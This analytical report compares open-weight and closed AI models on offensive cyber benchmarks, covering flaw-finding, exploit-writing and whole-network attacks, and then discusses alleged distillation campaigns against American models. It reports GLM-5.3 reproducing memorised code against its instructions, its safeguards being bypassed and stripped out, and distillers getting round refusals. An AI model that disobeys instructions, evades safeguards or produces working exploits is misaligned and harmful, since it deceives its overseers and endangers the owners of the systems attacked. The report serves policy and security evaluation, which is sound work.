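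Japan's AI safety institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If the same ratio held on *ExploitBench*, GLM-5.3 would score about 43 percent or more, slightly above GPT-5.5 and probably still below Mythos Preview. This rough check also supports April over February, though a doubling on one test may not carry over to another.

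The evidence for a longer lag comes from multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3 became available.

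In a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular also found that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. This problem can affect any public benchmark built on open-source software. It might make GLM-5.3 look better than it is, and so make its lag look shorter. But Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so the effect on the measured lag depends on whether GLM-5.3 or the closed models benefit more.

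### Has the lag shortened?

The best evidence that the lag has narrowed comes from AISI, the only one of the four evaluators to have measured hacking lags in both 2025 and 2026. On short tasks, the two open-weight models of 2026 were four and five months behind, compared with six to ten months in 2025. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, which is within the 2025 range, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind. AISI did not publish separate 2025 results for short tasks and cyber ranges, so it has shown a narrowing for isolated skills but has not established one for whole attacks.

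The gap on short tasks may have narrowed partly because those tasks have become easy for the best models. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and a much larger token budget, so the smaller task set doesn't explain the match.

CAISI's two figures suggest that the lag then held steady over the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 ten weeks later, and CAISI put both around four months behind the leading American models. For both figures to be right, Z.ai must have advanced in those ten weeks about as far as the leading American developers had between early February and late April. That period includes the April jump, which AISI had warned open-weight models might not replicate at their usual pace. If CAISI is right, the jump hardly delayed Z.ai.

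Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months in August doesn't establish that the gap has widened from four months in June, because the two figures come from different scales. CAISI and AISI both put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. If Epoch AI's lag places GLM-5.3 at about the same level, combining the figures would imply that Z.ai made no progress in hacking between the two models, which contradicts the Japanese finding of a doubling. More likely, Epoch AI's scale would have placed GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 and given it a longer lag in June as well. None of the four organisations has reported two hacking lags from the same scale, which would be needed to show a widening.

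The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the leaders improve. AISI estimates that the leaders' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that the leaders could handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower could. The six to ten months of 2025 correspond to 2.4 to 4.4 times, so the gap shrank by this measure too, although the ranges overlap. The conversion is fairly stable, since AISI reports that leaving any single model out of the estimate keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But it describes the trend before Mythos Preview. If the leaders now improve faster, a steady four-month lag covers a growing difference in ability.

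### The lag in general ability

Measurements of general ability don't show the same narrowing. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's general index. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The difference is small enough that it may reflect which models happened to be released in each period.

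Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months to cover. The four-month lag is shorter because other companies also advanced the frontier during that time and because the matching rule is lenient.

Evaluators differ on whether open-weight models are closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, than in general ability, at an average of four months, although its two figures cover different models and periods.

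One possible reason for CAISI's result is that its general scale includes PortBench, the private software test on which GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6, while both current hacking tests are public. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent in CAISI's run, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 percent for Mythos Preview.

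## Where the gap is wide and where it has closed

A lag of four months, or of six to seven, is an average over skills that open-weight models have acquired at different speeds. Between July and November 2026, several organisations published tests that measured those skills separately. In one, two Chinese open-weight models found at least as many flaws as any of five commercial models. In another, an open-weight model could not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws tested, while the leading models completed exploits for about 20.

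The testers had different amounts at stake. AISI and CAISI don't sell models, so their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 is the most independent evidence, although CAISI answers to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Epoch AI doesn't sell a model either. Vals AI, A Security and the consultancy Booz Allen sell services, and a surprising result is good publicity for them, but they don't compete with the developers they rank. The security firm Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

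Anthropic and Z.ai come last because each compared its own models with a rival's. Their agreement that GLM-5.3 is strong is weaker evidence than agreement between ordinary competitors would be, because that finding helps Z.ai win customers and supports Anthropic's warnings.

### Finding flaws

By reported benchmark scores, open-weight models have already caught up at finding flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws in open-source software. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai put Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, at 83.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. But according to EvoLink (2026), a vendor's blog, Z.ai's Chinese documentation lists 83.5 percent for GLM-5.3, which would put it last of the three.

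CyberGym also tests less than full vulnerability discovery. In the set-up that the Chinese security company NSFOCUS describes, the model receives the program's source code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. NSFOCUS built its own system around GLM-5.3, which solved about 95 percent of the tasks with up to four and a half hours for each. The extra software and time added roughly ten points, while the three leading models were within one point of each other, and scores are now too close to the maximum for CyberGym to rank those models.

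In CAISI's September tests, GLM-5.3 scored 40.4 percent on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4 percent on *ExploitGym* and 7.7 percent on OSS-Fuzz, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026). The index that put GLM-5.3 about four months behind includes these harder tests, which suggests there was a gap that CyberGym did not show. However, the index mixes discovery with exploit development.

Finding flaws in real software also requires separating them from noise. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that 759 raw crashes yielded nine confirmed new flaws. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Fasano and colleagues report that companies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These totals depend on how much software each side searched and how much computing it paid for, so they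 are weak evidence of which model is better.

A Security, an Israeli firm, avoided some of these problems in a test it published on November 23. It generated new web applications and planted flaws in them, so no model could have seen them in training. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the applications had realistic defences, including firewalls that filter suspicious requests and limits on how often a visitor can send requests. Each model powered the same system of four cooperating agents, worked through the same 100 leads and had three runs on labs with 14 flaws each.

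DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93 percent) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 12 (86 percent) per run, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across its three runs. The other commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, did worse. DeepSeek's one-flaw lead is too small to show that open-weight models are ahead, but the results are good evidence that they are at most slightly behind on web applications. The comparison didn't include Anthropic's models.

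DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out the discovery stage. The models followed up leads that the system had already supplied, so A Security was measuring something between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

New targets matter because a model can seem skilled when it is only recalling code it has memorised. Help Net Security reports that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when its instructions forbade it. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code during training. An intelligence agency searching software that only its target uses would get no benefit from such memorisation with any model, open or closed.

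Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes a three-month contest to find weaknesses in live networks run by government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. The security company Tenzai won it using Z.ai's open-weight models. Tenzai's own staff and software must also have contributed, so the result doesn't rank the models, but it does show that open-weight models were good enough for the winning team.

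### Writing exploits

Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and the leading models pulled further ahead on the harder task. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on both tasks using the same flaws. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some devices still have because nobody has installed the fix. The Anthropic team gave the company's models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages.

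Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the underlying flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11, but Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight and Opus 4.8 for only two. The gap in exploitation was wider on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them and Opus 4.8 with 15, but only Mythos Preview gained full control, using eight of the flaws. Anthropic was testing its own products, but it tested both models the same way, so the contrast between them is probably reliable.

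The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July showed a similar split. UK AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model on the 41 browser flaws in *ExploitBench*, and it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. *ExploitBench* gives credit for intermediate steps, so a model can score about a third of the marks without completing an attack. Those partial results could still save a skilled attacker time, but they are not usable by someone who needs the model to do the whole job.

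The evaluators called these results preliminary. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, they could run only some of their tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking rating rests on *ExploitBench* alone. Scores also shift between runs. CAISI's earlier assessment gave GLM-5.2 a different score, 21.4 percent, on the same benchmark. But that difference is too small to explain the gap between 0 and 20 completed attacks.

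About a month after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4 percent on *ExploitBench*, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on *ExploitGym*, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai had an incentive to publish flattering numbers, so its report that GLM-5.3 was well behind on these tests is more credible than its claim to a narrow lead on CyberGym. GLM-5.3's *ExploitBench* score is close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the set-ups may have differed.

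Anthropic's September comparison, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded nearly as often as "Mythos", supports the same conclusion. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, identifies the model as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, not the stronger Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on *ExploitBench*, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 if the attempts are independent, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between the two models. It shows that an open-weight model has reached Anthropic's April level, though Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well short of Mythos 5.

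These lower rates can't be compared directly with the leaders' 20 out of 41 in the Kimi K3 evaluation, because AISI and CAISI counted the flaws a model exploited, while Anthropic measured the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that occasionally exploits many flaws can have the same success rate per attempt as one that exploits a few flaws every time.

Anthropic also ran a private test in which a model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. Four successes against none is weak evidence on its own, but together with Kimi K3's failure on all 41 browser flaws, it suggests that by September only one open-weight developer had come close to Mythos Preview at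 writing exploits. DeepSeek's model did better than GLM-5.3 on A Security's web applications, so a model that is good at finding flaws isn't necessarily good at exploiting them.

The best independent evidence on GLM-5.3's exploits comes from a study of Firefox that Epoch AI published on October 29. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had long aimed to make attacks on the browser so expensive that only organisations with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them. It was writing about zero-days, which are harder to exploit because the attacker has no published fix to start from.

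Such an exploit is useful only until the victim updates. Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and its release to users, and Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Their test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, so their eight exploits can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's six. Even so, an open-weight model was writing exploits for a real product in October, which only one of Anthropic's models had done well in June.

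The cost can be even lower when people help the model. In another Anthropic test, researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for a known Chrome flaw, with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in fees. In a separate session with researchers, the full GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. Of these tests, this came closest to the zero-day work a state would need, but a single session with expert help doesn't give a success rate.

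GLM-5.3's safeguards would hardly slow an attacker. Simple methods got past them in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests, but the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also removed most of the refusals from the model itself, using about 2,200 GPU-hours and $4,400 in usage fees, according to IlSoftware.it. They thought an experienced group would need only about 600 hours.

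### Whole attacks

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network where GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, and its other nine runs ended at about step 15 on average. Four closed models on public sale had already completed the attack, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it an initial foothold.

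Small differences in reliability grow over a whole attack, because each step depends on the steps before it. Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, at each of the 32 steps and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of finishing is p³². A model that succeeds at each step 93 percent of the time finishes about one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about seven runs in ten, as the best closed model did. Real steps vary in difficulty and models do recover from mistakes, but the arithmetic shows how a follower can be nearly as good as the leaders at individual tasks and far behind over a whole attack.

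Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* introduced a set of multi-stage attacks because tests of isolated tasks no longer distinguished between the best models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on self-contained tasks. However, GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, and the other two models did better. Irregular attributed the difference to "sustained execution across long, dependent attack chains".

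GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between several machines, built alternative routes through the simulated networks and repaired its own scripts when they failed. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. The ten scenarios may have been easier or harder than the 13, so the two results are evidence of a large gap, but its size is unclear. The leading models also gained this ability only recently. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex, which had matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, completed none of the scenarios.

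Booz Allen's ranking suggests that the gap can be as wide among American models as between American and Chinese ones. On its index of whole attacks, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos scored 80, far ahead of xAI's Grok-4.5 (49), GPT-5.6 Sol (46), the Chinese models Kimi K3 (38) and GLM-5.2 (37), and Claude Opus 4.8 (36). Only Mythos succeeded in a harder version, in which the models started outside the network without a stolen password. But the ranking seems fragile if, according to the headline, a cheap piece of software could erase it.

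Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found the smallest gap in complete attacks. In November it tested models in two simulated corporate environments. In one, the model entered a company's network through its public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach another. A DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, according to the Russian technology site The Geek. OpenAI's most advanced model for hacking, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 percent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

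Part of the improvement since July may be real, because open-weight models were advancing quickly. But Vals AI counted the share of tasks completed, which is more forgiving than counting finished attacks. The models were also following multi-step instructions, which may have supplied some of the planning that GLM-5.2 had struggled with. Models eight points apart in tasks completed could be much further apart in how often they finish an attack without guidance.

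### Why a single lag misleads

| Skill | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | CyberGym | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Finding flaws | New web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% | A Security |
| Writing exploits | *ExploitBench*, arbitrary code execution | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | Leading models: 20 of 41 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
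| Writing exploits | *ExploitBench*, overall score | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Writing exploits | *ExploitBench*, complete exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts | Anthropic |
| Whole attacks | "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps | Leading US models: 28.5 of 32 steps | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Whole attacks | Irregular's scenarios (sets not identical) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | Irregular |
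| Whole attacks | Two simulated corporate environments | DeepSeek model: 73% of tasks | OpenAI's restricted model: 81% of tasks | Vals AI |

Combining these results into one lag would give a number that depended mainly on how many tests of each skill were included. The lag for finding flaws in ordinary software is close to zero on the available tests. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April leader at writing exploits by the end of the summer, but not with that model's successor. The lag for whole attacks is probably the longest, but it is also the least certain because the tests are few and measure different things.

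The right figure depends on what an attacker wants to do. A criminal who breaks into badly maintained websites needs to find common flaws, and an open-weight model already does that about as well as the commercial ones. The disabling first strike that Jim Mitre asked senators to imagine would need all three skills against well-defended targets. The attackers would have to find flaws that the rival had missed, defeat several layers of protection and then work inside its networks for a long time unnoticed. On the evidence so far, the leading closed models have their largest advantage in this combination of skills.

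The simulations may understate that advantage. AISI acknowledges that its ranges generally have no defenders or alarms, and that "The Last Ones" also has a deliberate route to the goal, so a model can rely on there being a way through. Failed attempts have no consequences on such a range, which makes an unreliable model look more capable than it would against a defended network. At Kimi K3's rate of one success in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, while an attacker using the best closed model would need only two. If the first failure alerted the staff and ended the operation, as it might on a defended network, the chance of success would be 10 percent with Kimi K3 and 70 percent with the best closed model. Both rates come from only ten runs, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

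A model's reliability in following instructions would also matter more to a state than to a criminal. DeepSeek's model reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5 percent of A Security's leads, compared with under 2.5 percent for the others. A Security thought this would matter little to attackers, but a government trying to stay hidden, or to disable one system without damaging neighbouring ones, would have good reason to worry about it.

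Many important targets are not well defended, however. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often go a long time without updates, because their owners can repair them only at fixed times or can't tolerate downtime. Exploits for publicly known flaws may be enough against such systems, and open-weight models can now write some of these exploits cheaply. A rival several months behind could therefore still retaliate against the power stations and hospitals of a state that leads in attacking hardened military networks.

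The gap in finding flaws also affects defence, because a rival can use its models to find and repair flaws in its own software, even if those models couldn't exploit them. This would shorten the useful life of the leader's attacks, but only where the rival searches the right software and installs the repairs in time. CyberGym doesn't test whether a rival would find the same flaws as the leader, because it gives models a description of each flaw.

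## Copying a leading model by distillation

Distillation means training a model on a leading model's answers to questions, which can save a follower a great deal of work. American developers and the White House say that Chinese companies have done this on an enormous scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the rapid progress of those companies depends on it "in significant part". If so, how long a lead lasts depends partly on who can use the leading models and what those models will answer, and the leading developers have some control over both.

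Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that train on the answers of a competitor's model without permission.

### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

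L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Hinton and his colleagues first flattened both sets, using

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

where zᵢ is the raw score the model gives token i and τ, the temperature, is greater than 1. Flattening gives more weight to the teacher's less likely choices, which also carry information. Suppose the teacher has written "the program never checks the" and gives "length" a probability of 70 percent and "size" 20 percent. The student learns from this one position that either word would do and that the first is more usual.

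A developer distilling its own model can use these probabilities, or even the model's inner activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A customer of a paid service typically sees only the text. If the teacher writes "length", the loss at that position is −log q for "length", and the student learns nothing about "size". But over many samples the teacher writes "length" 70 percent of the time and "size" 20 percent, so the average loss approaches the classic one. Copying from text therefore has the same target as copying from probabilities but needs far more queries.

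The follower begins by choosing questions that exercise the skill it wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an example from hacking. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, its researchers allegedly turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag puzzles and put them to the top model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

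The follower then filters the transcripts it has collected. Capture-the-flag puzzles suit this step because a program can check each answer and discard failed attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, the follower trains its model to reproduce the remaining transcripts token by token. The follower can also use reinforcement learning, in which its model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires many tasks and a way to score the attempts, and a leading model can supply both. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

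Filtering is one reason a student can be better than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a certain puzzle 30 percent of the time. If the follower asks ten times, it has a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one correct solution. The student then trains on a correct solution to a puzzle its teacher usually fails.

Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers because they show what to examine first, when to abandon an idea and how to check a result. Step-by-step reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. The leading developer pays for many failed attempts before its model reasons well, and the follower gets the result without paying for those attempts.

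Distillation from a model's text outputs copies only part of the teacher. The text leaves out the probabilities of the words the teacher did not choose, and it doesn't cover skills that nobody asked about. Some services, now including Claude, show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full version, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's ability also depends on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much computing it has for training. Anthropic points out that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over either, so the copy may answer requests that the original would refuse.

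### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI made the first of the year's accusations on February 12, in a memo to a US House committee. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported.

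Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on February 23. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, which ran from April 22 to June 5. The September report extended the accusations to seven companies.

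| Company | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
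| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic gave no such counts for SenseTime, which it says bought other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax's later activity. The counts also measure different things. Most of Z.ai's exchanges, for example, were used to clean up transcripts it had already collected, so its count overstates how much new material it obtained.

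OpenAI's second accusation, on September 30, concerned a much smaller campaign. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that it began on July 1 and reached up to 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, on July 24 and 25. OpenAI shut it down by July 28. The company linked a core group of participants to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to the same group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, so the campaign's busiest days came too late to shape that model.

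Anthropic can count the exchanges directly because they took place on its own service. To link them to companies, it relied on request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It says, for instance, that metadata from one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That may well be right, but Anthropic has not published the records outsiders would need to check it.

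The claim that the answers improved the followers' models has the least support. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not say how much they improved those models. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look like a failure of those limits.

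In the same report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, anyone who tested either company's model through its service might sometimes have been testing Claude, and the measured lag would then be too short. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, avoid this risk.

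### The White House memorandum

The American government adopted the accusation on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the government would share more information with developers, help them detect the practice and look for ways to hold those responsible to account.

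The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns and list those responsible, and would let it sanction them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

In July Kratsios made the more specific charge that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model to build Kimi K3, CyberScoop reported. Beijing rejected this and said that Chinese AI had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot has also denied using distillation to develop its models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had no obvious reason to protect Moonshot, thought it too early to say whether the company had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty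 Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

Outside researchers disagreed about the evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several said there was none, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3's training data contained text written by Claude. But such text is also all over the internet, and the finding doesn't show which Claude model wrote it or how Moonshot got it.

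Anthropic's own report in September did not fully support the charge. It described a large distillation campaign by Moonshot but named only Opus models, the tier below Fable, as targets. The one case it described involving Fable was an attempt that Z.ai abandoned.

### Whether copies fall short

Kratsios also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If that were true, open-weight models built by distillation would be weaker than their scores suggest, and lags calculated from public tests would be shorter than the real ones.

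Kimi K3 seems to fit the description. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some general benchmarks, including programming, according to The Insider, but it completed no exploits on *ExploitBench*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this difference. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little exploit writing. A model trained mostly on them would do well at programming and badly at exploits.

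The explanation is plausible, but Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same contrast, and nobody suggests that it is a poor copy of a competitor's model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, it came close to Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. Writing exploits is hard, and Moonshot may not have trained K3 for it. Z.ai also allegedly distilled American models, yet its GLM-5.3 wrote exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview.

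*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published a day after Kratsios's memorandum, provides the clearest evidence against his claim. Noah Lebovic and his colleagues built a private test from ten vulnerabilities they had found themselves, one of which let an intruder take over accounts at a major American bank. A model earned a perfect score on a scenario only if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. Since the flaws were not public, no developer could have tuned its model to them. Lebovic ran the models with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens.

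GLM-5.1, which critics accused Z.ai of distilling from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on Lebovic's test. So did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which faced the same accusation. A much smaller Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. Lebovic published the results 78 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.1 had already been out for a few weeks, so Z.ai took well under three months to pass Opus 4.6 on this test.

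Ten scenarios is a small sample, and most seem to involve websites and business applications, where open-weight models have done well in other tests. A good result there is weak evidence about attacks on a browser's inner workings. If Z.ai and Alibaba did distil Opus 4.6, the result does show that a distilled model can do at least as well as its teacher on a test it hasn't seen. If they didn't, they matched it by other means, which would make distillation less important to the lag.

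Lebovic also found support for Kratsios in an earlier model, Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5, which had scored well on public benchmarks but did far worse on Lebovic's test. GLM-5.2's weak score on CAISI's private software test also supports Kratsios. So public scores have overstated the ability of some of these models, but not all, and an evaluator can't tell which from the accusation of distillation alone.

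### What a model that refuses gives away

Hacking ability is difficult to distill mainly because the most useful answers are the hardest to obtain. A student model that learns by imitating finished exploits needs a teacher model that will write them. Public versions of the leading models increasingly refuse, and only selected partners can use the strongest versions.

Z.ai's experience suggests that refusals help. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to extract hacking ability from Fable, but Fable's safeguards blocked the attempt and the company eventually gave up. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported Anthropic's claim, based on early evidence, that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent.

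A cut of that size may still leave many exchanges. If Anthropic's safeguards had stopped 99 percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would be nearly four times Xiaomi's entire campaign. Anthropic's own experiments found that distillation could bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, though Anthropic didn't say how many fewer.

Followers can also switch to copying another model. Z.ai's staff moved from Fable to Opus 4.6 and the other American company's model because, according to Anthropic, they thought the safeguards there were weaker. IBTimes UK describes a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has confirmed this with public evidence. A follower needs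 only one strong model that will answer, so what it can copy depends largely on the least protected of the leading models.

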